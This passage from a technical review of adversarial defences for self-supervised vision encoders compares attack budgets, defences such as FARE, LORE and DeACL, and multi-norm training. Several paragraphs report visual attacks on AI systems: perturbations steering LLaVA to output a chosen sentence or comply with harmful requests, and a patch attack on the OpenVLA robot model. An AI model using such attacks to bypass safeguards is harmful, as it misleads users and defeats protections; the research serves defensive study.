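More recent work has begun to measure which directions attacks take. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so that the directions of different features overlap. For a linear encoder with matrix W_e and an ℓ2 budget, they proved that the perturbation that most increases the score of a rival k relative to y is

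δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_y)

This is the task-specific attack from the ellipse example, mapped back to pixel space. In small linear networks, the perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the head to between 2 and 10 dimensions. For each successful attack, they used the head's weights alone to predict how the scores of the eight classes not directly involved would change, and compared this prediction with the actual change. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions but only 0.16 with 10. In networks without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 when 29 dimensions captured most of the variation in the embeddings, and 0.79 when stronger weight decay reduced that number to 6.

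The low correlations are consistent with the margin argument because Stevinson and colleagues left out the original and target classes, so the figures describe only an attack's side effects on the other classes. With more room in the embedding, attacks moved mainly along the directions of the original and target classes and disturbed the others less. A ten-class head on DINO's 768 dimensions probably has plenty of room too. However, all these transformers learned from labels and none had adversarial training. Stevinson and colleagues leave open how adversarial training would change the geometry.

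Çağatan and colleagues measured self-supervised encoders directly, though without a defence. They used a one-step attack on the classification loss and computed

D = average of (1 − cos) between clean and attacked scores / average of (1 − cos) between clean and attacked embeddings

A value of D above 1 means that the class scores turned more than the embedding did. On CIFAR-10, D was 3.2 for DINO, which lost 71% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. Across the eight encoders, D accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. After full fine-tuning, it accounted for only 5% to 52%.

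This is the most direct evidence that a head can amplify small changes in a self-supervised embedding, but it is limited. Eight encoders are few for a regression, and Çağatan and colleagues warn that attacks with many steps may behave differently. The angle between score vectors also does not measure the margin, since the score vector can rotate considerably without changing the top class.

The same geometry may explain why the defended DINO fails, but this is still a conjecture. Testing it would require running both attacks on that encoder and recording, for each image, the clean margin, how far each attack moved the embedding, and the component of that movement along w_y − w_k.

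## When embedding-space training does stop task-specific attacks

Embedding-space training protects every head from task-specific attacks if it makes the embedding hard enough to move in every direction. Several encoders trained this way, without labels or heads, have kept a good part of their accuracy when an attacker maximised the head's error. Their results can also be used to test the proposed explanations for why the defended DINO failed.

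### DeACL on small images

DeACL itself is the strongest early counterexample. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, froze them and added linear heads trained on clean images. They then attacked the models through the heads with the same 8/255 budget as in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for DeACL and three earlier self-supervised defences.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
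|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 23.38 | 49.53 | 18.79 | 8.66 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 47.51 | 20.97 | 16.33 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 48.34 | 27.67 | 19.78 |
| DeACL | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 | 52.79 | 30.74 | 20.34 |

Adversarial training with labels gave 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 21.61% on CIFAR-100. DeACL came within about a point of both figures, using labels only to train the head. Starting the student from random weights instead of the teacher's made little difference (44.63% on CIFAR-10), so the robustness comes from the second stage of training.

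Results for embedding-space defences tested only with plain PGD are probably too high, however. Under PGD, DeACL appears to beat training with labels by four or five points on both datasets. Under AutoAttack, DeACL scores 9 to 10 points lower than under PGD, while the encoder trained with labels scores only about 4 points lower. RoCL drops 16 points on CIFAR-10.

### FARE on CLIP and on the language models that use it

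CLIP classifies images without a trained head. Its text encoder embeds each class name, and the image gets the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. These text embeddings act as a fixed linear head that FARE never uses in training, so attacking the classifier is a fair test of transfer.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran this test on CLIP's large vision transformer, ViT-L/14, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack at 100 steps each. At 4/255, the original encoder's accuracy fell to zero on all 14 datasets. After FARE training at 4/255, accuracy under attack was 33.3% on ImageNet (70.4% on clean images) and averaged 32.4% on the 13 other datasets (61.1% on clean images). TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet labels and attacks the classifier directly, averaged 31.9% on the same 13 datasets but did much better on ImageNet itself, with 44.3%.

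FARE also protected two systems that pass CLIP's output to a language model. An attack at 4/255 cut the captioning score of one of them, LLaVA, from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder and from 102.4 to 40.9 with the FARE encoder. Question-answering accuracy fell from 74.5% to zero with the original and from 68.3% to 30.5% with FARE. These attacks maximised the error of the language model's output, which is many layers after the embeddings used in FARE's loss.

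In a second test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as an instruction to sell one's stocks, rather than just any mistake. The attack ran for 10,000 steps on each of 150 combinations of image and sentence. At 4/255, it always succeeded against the original encoder and never against the one trained by FARE at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the attack needs many steps. At 2/255, about 40% of attempts failed even against the undefended model when the attack stopped after 500 steps.

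On ImageNet images, attacks at 4/255 moved the original encoder's embedding by a mean squared distance of 903.8. With the FARE encoder, the attacked embedding was 81.9 from the original clean embedding, an elevenfold reduction. More than half of that 81.9 was present without any attack, because fine-tuning had moved the clean embeddings by 47.6. The attacks still moved the FARE embedding enough to halve accuracy on ImageNet.

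### DINOv2 with an ImageNet head

CLIP learned from captions, so the more direct evidence for self-supervised encoders comes from DINOv2. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned its small and base versions on ImageNet with FARE and with their own method, LORE. They attacked an ImageNet classification head with APGD, the self-adjusting PGD variant from AutoAttack.

| Encoder and method | Training budget | Clean (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) | Attack at 8/255 (%) |
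|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FARE | 4/255 | 69.2 | 30.7 | 2.9 |
| Small, LORE | 4/255 | 77.3 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Small, FARE | 8/255 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 8.1 |
| Small, LORE | 8/255 | 75.1 | 36.8 | 13.7 |
| Base, FARE | 4/255 | 78.3 | 44.0 | 6.5 |
| Base, LORE | 4/255 | 80.2 | 49.6 | 11.2 |
| Base, FARE | 8/255 | 69.4 | 44.1 | 16.0 |
| Base, LORE | 8/255 | 80.5 | 48.5 | 21.8 |

At 4/255, the base encoder trained with FARE classified 44.0% of images correctly among 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Training that never involves the task can therefore give an encoder from the DINO family substantial protection against a task-specific attack.

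Some details limit the comparison between methods. The head stayed fixed while the encoder changed, so an encoder whose clean embeddings drifted would lose accuracy that a retrained head might recover. This probably exaggerates LORE's advantage over FARE, which has no separate limit on drift. The DINOv2 results come from a single attack, and the full AutoAttack might lower them. The main text and the list of training settings give ImageNet as the dataset, but an appendix table lists ImageNet-100, an easier subset with 100 classes.

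These methods are unlikely to work merely by hiding useful gradients. When Khodabandeh and colleagues ran the gradient-free Square Attack at 4/255 on a CLIP encoder trained with FARE, accuracy was 30.0%, well above accuracy under the gradient attacks. If the training had only hidden useful gradients, the gradient-free attack should have lowered accuracy more than the others did.

### How much the budget explains

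The defended DINO was trained with a budget of 4/255 but attacked at 8/255. The same mismatch sharply reduced accuracy on DINOv2, where the base encoder trained with FARE at 4/255 fell from 44.0% under attacks at 4/255 to 6.5% at 8/255. If Kowalczuk and colleagues had attacked their encoder at 4/255, they might well have reported partial success.

Matching the training budget to the attack budget improves accuracy under attack, but it remains low. Training at 8/255 raised FARE's accuracy at 8/255 from 6.5% to 16.0%, still less than a quarter of its clean accuracy. LORE reached 21.8%. A larger training budget had an even weaker effect on CLIP's smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Khodabandeh and colleagues report results for attacks at 8/255 only for the three largest training budgets.

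| Training budget | FARE: clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | LORE: clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.6 | 0.3 | – | 57.4 | 0.7 | – |
| 2/255 | 52.9 | 3.2 | – | 55.7 | 5.7 | – |
| 4/255 | 42.6 | 10.7 | – | 50.1 | 17.8 | – |
| 6/255 | 33.0 | 11.6 | 1.9 | 42.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| 8/255 | 27.6 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 41.3 | 21.7 | 7.5 |
| 10/255 | 23.2 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 40.5 | 21.1 | 8.0 |

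Training with a budget well below the attack budget gives almost no protection. Above a training budget of 4/255, though, FARE gains little robustness at either attack budget and loses a lot of clean accuracy. LORE, which limits the drift of clean embeddings, benefits more from a larger training budget. The difference is larger on CLIP's ViT-B/16, tested on ImageNet-100, where raising the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 moved accuracy under 8/255 attacks from 2.2% to 2.3% with FARE and from 9.1% to 17.8% with LORE.

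Part of the difficulty is the size of the attack budget. Schlarmann and colleagues describe 4/255 as standard for ImageNet, while 8/255 comes from work on CIFAR-10. The same budget allows a much more effective attack on a larger image, because the attacker can change every value by the full budget and a 224-pixel image has 49 times as many values as a 32-pixel one. When training and attack both used 8/255, the ViT-B/32 encoder trained with FARE kept only 8.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.2% on STL-10. Compared with these figures, the benchmark's 2% and 23% for DINO look less unusual.

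The budget is therefore the best-supported reason for the low scores under task-specific attacks, but it does not by itself explain why the embedding-space attack at 8/255 did so much less harm. The two attacks may start to succeed at different budgets. A task-specific attack pushes the embedding towards the nearest class boundary, so it reaches that boundary at a smaller budget than an attack that ignores where the boundary is. Both attacks might do little at 2/255 and succeed at 16/255, with the widest gap between them somewhere in between. Measuring accuracy under both attacks at several budgets would show whether the gap is widest around 8/255, but Khodabandeh and colleagues report only the task-specific curve.

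The budget at which a defence breaks also depends on the attacker's goal. Schlarmann and colleagues used attacked images to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. With FARE trained at 4/255, it complied with 13 when the image was clean and 16 when the attack budget was 32/255. With the original encoder, the number rose from 12 to 28. Compliance with FARE rose sharply only at 64/255, to 23 requests. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that stronger attacks of this kind may exist, so the result could overstate the protection.

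### Training on attacks against a fixed encoder

Kowalczuk and colleagues describe their training images as attacks on the original encoder, whereas DeACL's training images were attacks on the current student. No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches for embedding-space training, but a test by Schlarmann and colleagues suggests what would happen. They took images attacked at 4/255 to mislead systems using the original CLIP encoder and gave them to the same systems with FARE encoders instead.

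| System, with FARE trained at 4/255 | Caption score, clean images | Attack made on the original encoder | Attack made on the FARE encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 74.1 | 79.9 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

Attacks on the original encoder did not measurably harm the fine-tuned one. (The scores are slightly higher than for clean images because the attacked images are a sample of 500.) Attacks on the fine-tuned encoder itself harmed it a great deal, which supports the worry that a student trained only on attacks against the original would stay vulnerable to attacks on itself.

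Fixed training images are a less convincing explanation than the budget. The defended DINO's resistance to the embedding-space attack counts against this explanation. Slightly outdated attacks also don't seem to be a problem, since LORE uses each perturbation for five updates and still works.

Weight decay, which the benchmark also omitted, looks less important than the DeACL experiments suggested. When Schlarmann and colleagues varied it tenfold for FARE on CLIP's ViT-B/32, accuracy under attack changed by at most 0.2 points. However, neither setting was zero, and FARE's two epochs of training leave less time for overfitting than the hundred used for DINO.

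### Matching images or easier classes

In the FARE results for CLIP's ViT-B/32, with training and attack both at 4/255, the encoder was fine-tuned on ImageNet but was not most robust there. This suggests that the change from ImageNet to other datasets, which Kowalczuk and colleagues blamed, is not the main cause. The last column gives accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Share kept (%) |
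|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, varied objects | 101 | 78.1 | 46.3 | 59 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 55.9 | 19.7 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 35.8 | 11.8 | 33 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 1,000 | 27.1 | 8.7 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 42.6 | 10.7 | 25 |
| Oxford Pets, breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 71.8 | 16.2 | 23 |
| Flowers, species | 102 | 36.1 | 6.4 | 18 |
| FGVC Aircraft, models of aircraft | 100 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
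| Stanford Cars, models of car | 196 | 36.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The encoder kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack on ImageNet, its training set, than on five datasets it had not seen. The comparison with ImageNet-Sketch is the most informative, because that dataset has the same 1,000 classes but shows them as drawings. Clean accuracy was more than a third lower on the drawings, but the encoder kept a slightly larger share of it. The larger CLIP encoder kept similar shares on both, 30.9% on the drawings and 33.3% on ImageNet. Drawings may be harder to attack for other reasons, such as their strong outlines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar images. But the results are difficult to reconcile with a defence that works only on images like those it was trained on.

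The classes seem to matter more. Each additional class gives an attack another wrong label to push the image towards, and the attack only has to reach the nearest one. With matched training data, DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 20% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. But the number of classes alone explains little. The encoder kept 59% of its accuracy on Caltech-101 and 6% on the aircraft dataset, although the two have about the same number of classes.

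The two datasets differ in how similar their classes are. On Caltech-101 the model has to tell a piano from a starfish, while on the aircraft dataset it has to distinguish variants of the same airliner. If the embeddings of two images from different classes are a distance D apart, at least one of the images has a safe distance of D/2 or less, whatever head the developer trains, because a flat boundary between them cannot be further than D/2 from both. When classes are similar, D is small for many pairs of images, so a defence that makes the embedding three times harder to move may still not be enough to protect them.

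Image resolution complicates the comparison. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 images at their original small sizes, before enlarging them for the encoder. This gives the attacker far fewer values to change, which makes the encoder look more robust on these datasets. Khodabandeh and colleagues used the same datasets and attacks, and may also have attacked the images before enlarging them. The main conclusion does not depend on these three datasets, since Caltech-101 gave the highest share of all.

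Training data still has some influence. Under attack, the embeddings of the supervised encoders tested by Nern and colleagues moved much more on unfamiliar images, and TeCoA's advantage on ImageNet disappeared on other datasets. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) argue in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP overfits to its training set, citing its higher accuracy than the original CLIP on clean images from that set. Their evidence comes from methods that train with labels, as TeCoA does. FARE did not improve CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet in either of the studies above, so the argument does not clearly extend to embedding-space training.

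Similarity between classes can explain low scores on ImageNet or Stanford Cars, but not why the defended DINO failed on CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes. The large attack budget, the low resolution of the images and the differences between DeACL and FARE remain better candidate explanations for that failure.

### Segmentation and depth

All the successes so far are in classification, captioning, question answering or the similarity tests by Croce and colleagues. No one seems to have published a test of attacks through a segmentation or depth head on a DINOv2 encoder that was adversarially fine-tuned in embedding space. The same may be true of DINOv3, though that is less certain. There therefore appears to be no direct evidence against the benchmark's results for the original DINO, where the defence barely helped on either task.

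Work that attacks DINOv2 through these heads has mostly tried other defences. Belousov and colleagues filter the image before it reaches the encoder. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines several sets of DINOv2 features, passes them to a linear depth head, and attacks that head with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* tests how well a defended DINOv2 locates defects in product photographs, but the defence shifts the image by random amounts at test time, so the results don't measure the robustness of the encoder alone.

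The nearest substitute is *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which protects DINOv2 by adding extra tokens instead of retraining the encoder. Under PGD on the head's cross-entropy, the base version's accuracy on ImageNet rose from zero to 50.0%, and its mIoU on ADE20k rose from 3.1 to 23.4. Under an embedding-space attack, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features rose from 0.05 to 0.92. If the task-specific attacks took the added tokens into account, these results are evidence that the defence gave some protection against both types of attack and on both tasks.

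Classification and segmentation did not improve together, however. Across the defended versions of DINOv2, classification accuracy under attack ranged from 30.5% to 63.1%, while segmentation mIoU stayed between 16.2 and 25.9. The version with the lowest accuracy had a higher mIoU than one with almost twice its accuracy. Good results on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that segmentation will withstand attack.

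### The missing comparison

The failed DINO encoder and the partly successful DINOv2 encoders differ in their original training, fine-tuning loss, optimiser, length of fine-tuning, test datasets and heads. A controlled comparison would start from the benchmark's set-up and change one thing at a time:

| Change to the defended DINO | Result if this was the main cause of failure |
|---|---|
| Attack at 2/255 and 4/255 as well as 8/255 | Accuracy under the task-specific attack is high at 4/255 and collapses by 8/255 |
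| Fine-tune at 8/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 rises sharply |
| Attack the current student during training, or confirm that the code already does so | The gap between the two attacks narrows |
| Test on ImageNet, or fine-tune on unlabelled images from the test dataset | Matching the data restores most of the accuracy |
| Replace DeACL's loss with FARE's | FARE succeeds where DeACL failed, with everything else equal |

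Researchers should test every encoder against both attacks on classification, segmentation and depth, with heads retrained in the same way, and record how far each attack moves the CLS and patch tokens. To test the effect of the data fairly on classification, they would also need to keep the number and similarity of the classes fixed.

The compute required is modest. The first change and the ImageNet test require no new encoder. Fine-tuning is also much faster than one would expect from the benchmark's 100 epochs. Khodabandeh and colleagues brought the base DINOv2 to 35% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 with 56 minutes of FARE training on four H100 GPUs.

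## Perturbations in another norm, patches and corruptions

An attacker can get past a defence without changing objective by using perturbations that the defence was not trained on. DeACL, FARE and LORE all train against ℓ∞ perturbations, which may change every pixel value but only slightly. This excludes large changes to a few pixels, a sticker placed in view of a camera, and heavy blur and noise, which can harm a model even without an attacker.

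### One perturbation, three sizes

The ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation's largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm measures its overall length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The table gives the size of three perturbations to a 224 × 224 colour image in each norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
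| 20 values change by 0.67 each | 0.67 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| All 7,500 values in a patch of 50 × 50 pixels change by 0.5 | 0.5 | 43.3 | 3,750 |

Changing 20 values by 0.67 each gives a perturbation with only a quarter of the ℓ2 norm of one that changes every value by 8/255. But each of those 20 changes is about 21 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so training an encoder within that limit never includes such perturbations.

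The norm also determines which weaknesses an attacker can exploit. For small changes, the margin of the correct class responds roughly linearly to the pixel values, with some gradient g. The most that an attacker with budget ε can cut from the margin is then

- ε · Σ |gᵢ| with an ℓ∞ budget
- ε · √( Σ gᵢ² ) with an ℓ2 budget
- ε · max |gᵢ| with an ℓ1 budget

Suppose network A relies on 10,000 pixel values, with a gradient of 0.001 for each, and network B relies on ten, with a gradient of 0.1 for each. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 cuts A's margin by 0.31 and B's by 0.03. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 5 cuts A's margin by 0.005 and B's by 0.5. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours networks like B, which are vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks, while training against ℓ1 attacks favours networks like A.

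### When one kind of robustness rules out another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this conflict can be unavoidable. In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two kinds of feature:

- one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

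If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03, and a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But the sum of all the weak features averages +300 or −300, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can hardly change x₀ but can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves their sum from an average of +300 to −300. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can lower the sum only from 300 to 298. A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses only the sum resists the ℓ1 attack.

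Combining the features differently does not solve the problem. Suppose an example of class +1 has x₀ = +1. The ℓ1 attacker sets x₀ to −1 and leaves the weak features with a mean of +η. Suppose another example, of class −1, has x₀ = −1. The ℓ∞ attacker leaves x₀ alone and raises the mean of the weak features from −η to +η. The two attacks therefore give examples from opposite classes the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one class is wrong for the other. The same pairing works for the remaining combinations of label and x₀. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

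Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to ℓ∞ noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts are almost as incompatible in this setting. They point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the proofs do not establish whether the same is true for photographs.

On CIFAR-10 the conflict was milder and lopsided. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 7.84 for ℓ1, and measured union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but its union accuracy was only 16.4%. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks had a union accuracy of 53.1%, so it had gained considerable ℓ∞ robustness as well. Training against both attacks raised union accuracy to 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% that one network could have reached if the two goals did not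 conflict.

An attacker can also mix perturbation types in a single image. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, the accuracy of a network trained on both fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, for a network trained on both types.

Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how a network can appear robust in another norm when it isn't. Networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together seemed to resist gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but accuracy was only about 50% once the tests included gradient-free attacks. The first layer had learned to output zero for any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attack cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so it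 doesn't direct PGD to brighten the pixel even though doing so would help the attack.

### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training. The "max" version trains on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over norms p of max over δ in S_p of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S_p is the set of perturbations within the budget for norm p. The "avg" version replaces the maximum over norms with the mean. Both need a separate attack for every norm, so three norms roughly triple the cost of training.

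Later methods tried to reduce that computation or improve the result. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, which runs a single attack but tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the most harmful one. SAT picks one norm at random for each batch. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduced E-AT, which uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, one per batch. It more often picks the norm in which the network is making more errors.

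E-AT leaves out ℓ2 attacks for a geometric reason. If a linear classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation in the ℓ1 set and every one in the ℓ∞ set, it must also do so for any weighted average of them. These averages contain an ℓ2 ball with a radius of about

√( ε₁ · ε∞ )

With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, this radius is about 0.6, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the union of the two sets has a radius of 0.22. Neural networks are not linear, but when Croce and Hein varied the two budgets while keeping their product constant, ℓ2 robustness hardly changed.

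The methods were compared by fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for three epochs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Avg | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
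| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks alone gave useful protection against ℓ2 attacks but almost none against ℓ1 attacks. Every multi-norm method closed most of that gap but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by three to five points. E-AT did so with about as much compute as training in a single norm.

The same happens with vision transformers, though at lower accuracy. Croce and Hein fine-tuned XCiT-S, a small transformer already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, for one epoch on ImageNet. With budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, union accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%, and ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4%.

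*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) aims to reduce these losses. It finds the two norms that conflict most, usually ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and trains on the worse of the two attacks for each image. A second term in the training loss pulls the network's output under one attack towards its output under the other, but only for images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack it already resists. When training from scratch, RAMP also trains on clean images in parallel. In each layer, it adds part of the resulting weight update to the adversarial one if the two point in broadly the same direction.

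RAMP's advantage depends on the setting. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, its union accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for "max" training, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, XCiT-S reached 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, though clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower with RAMP. ResNet-50 reached 20.9% with RAMP and 17.8% with E-AT, but Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% for E-AT with the same starting network, so that gain is doubtful.

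All these experiments used classifiers trained with labels. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a self-supervised encoder against several norms, although the DINO benchmark's proposal to combine several attacks drew on this work. The adaptation looks straightforward. FARE's loss, for example, would become

max over norms p of max over δ in S_p of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖₂²

E-AT's shortcut should also carry over. For a linear encoder, the largest value of this distance over all weighted averages of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations occurs in one of the two original sets, so limiting it on those sets limits it for every weighted average. An encoder trained this way might still fail against task-specific attacks, because its loss would treat directions in embedding space as FARE's does now.

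### RoCL's results in unseen norms

Kim and colleagues reported that a self-supervised encoder trained only against ℓ∞ attacks resisted most ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks better than networks trained adversarially with labels. They trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 with RoCL, their contrastive defence, then froze it and attacked its linear head. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 7.84 | ℓ1, 12 |
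|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | 92.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 13.0 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, with labels | 81.6 | 44.5 | 72.3 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 55.7 |
| RoCL | 83.7 | 40.3 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 76.2 |

RoCL was slightly weaker than adversarial training with labels against attacks in the norm both were trained on, but 20 points better against the larger ℓ1 attack. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that keeping an image's identity stable in embedding space is a more fundamental defence against attacks in general. They name the smaller ℓ1 attack as the one exception to RoCL's advantage, but their table shows the exception is the smaller ℓ2 attack.

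The ℓ1 scores are almost certainly too high. At a budget of 7.84, the undefended network kept 28.5% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's undefended CIFAR-10 network fell to zero. The discrepancy is larger for adversarial training with labels. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, Kim and colleagues measured 55.7% accuracy for a ResNet-18, while Croce and Hein measured between 6% and 8% for similar networks. The two groups' results agree to within one percentage point at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so it is probable that the networks were comparable and that Kim and colleagues' ℓ1 attack was too weak.

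An ℓ1 attack can be weak in two known ways. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so 20 such steps can alter at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an attack that changes many values at each step. Croce and Hein (2021) found in *Mind the Box* that established ℓ1 attacks did not properly account for pixel values having to stay between 0 and 1. Using a stronger attack that did, they showed that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. Kim and colleagues describe their ℓ1 attack only as PGD, so either flaw could have affected it.

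The ℓ2 results are more believable but still odd. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25 lowered RoCL's accuracy by 17 points, but doubling the budget lowered it by less than three more, compared with 13 more for the network trained with labels. An attack that made full use of the larger budget would probably have lowered RoCL's accuracy further.

RoCL's advantage in unseen norms was also inconsistent. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-18 adversarially with labels, accuracy was 56% at both the larger ℓ2 and the larger ℓ1 budget, close to that of ordinary adversarial training. With ResNet-50, the same procedure gave 70% and 79%. No one appears to have retested RoCL with stronger ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Its results in these norms are weak evidence that self-supervised defences generalise better, because its ℓ∞ accuracy fell so much when others replaced PGD with AutoAttack.

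*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a smaller benefit from self-supervision. It first trains a network adversarially to recognise how far an image has been rotated, then fine-tunes it adversarially with class labels. Against 12 types of attack absent from training, this network did between 1.03% and 6.53% better than one that learned both tasks at once. But the fine-tuning used labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about a frozen self-supervised encoder.

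### Patches on images and in front of robots

Croce and Hein also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in different norms against visible adversarial patches and coloured frames around the image. The last column gives accuracy when, for each image, the attacker can choose among eight unseen attacks, which also include artificial fog, snow and distortion.

| Norm used in training | Patches (%) | Frames (%) | Any of eight attacks (%) |
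|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 21.6 | 26.2 | 2.0 |
| ℓ2 | 25.0 | 17.7 | 4.5 |
| ℓ1 | 41.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ (E-AT) | 37.7 | 30.5 | 15.9 |

ℓ1 training helped most against patches, which makes sense because both kinds of attack concentrate large changes on few pixels. Training in two norms gave broader protection than training in one, but an attacker with a free choice among the eight attacks still defeated the classifier on most images.

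These classifiers also learned from labels. Results for self-supervised encoders were worse. In the earlier AdvEncoder experiments, adversarial training gave no protection against that attack's patches. An obvious response is to train the encoder on patches directly.

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attack OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Its visual encoder combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. The attack uses one patch of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, across many scenes. The patch is optimised to move every patch token away from its clean value and to disturb the match between those tokens and the words of the instruction. This requires the model's encoders, but not the large language model or any details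 of the robot.

To defend OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the visual encoder f to minimise

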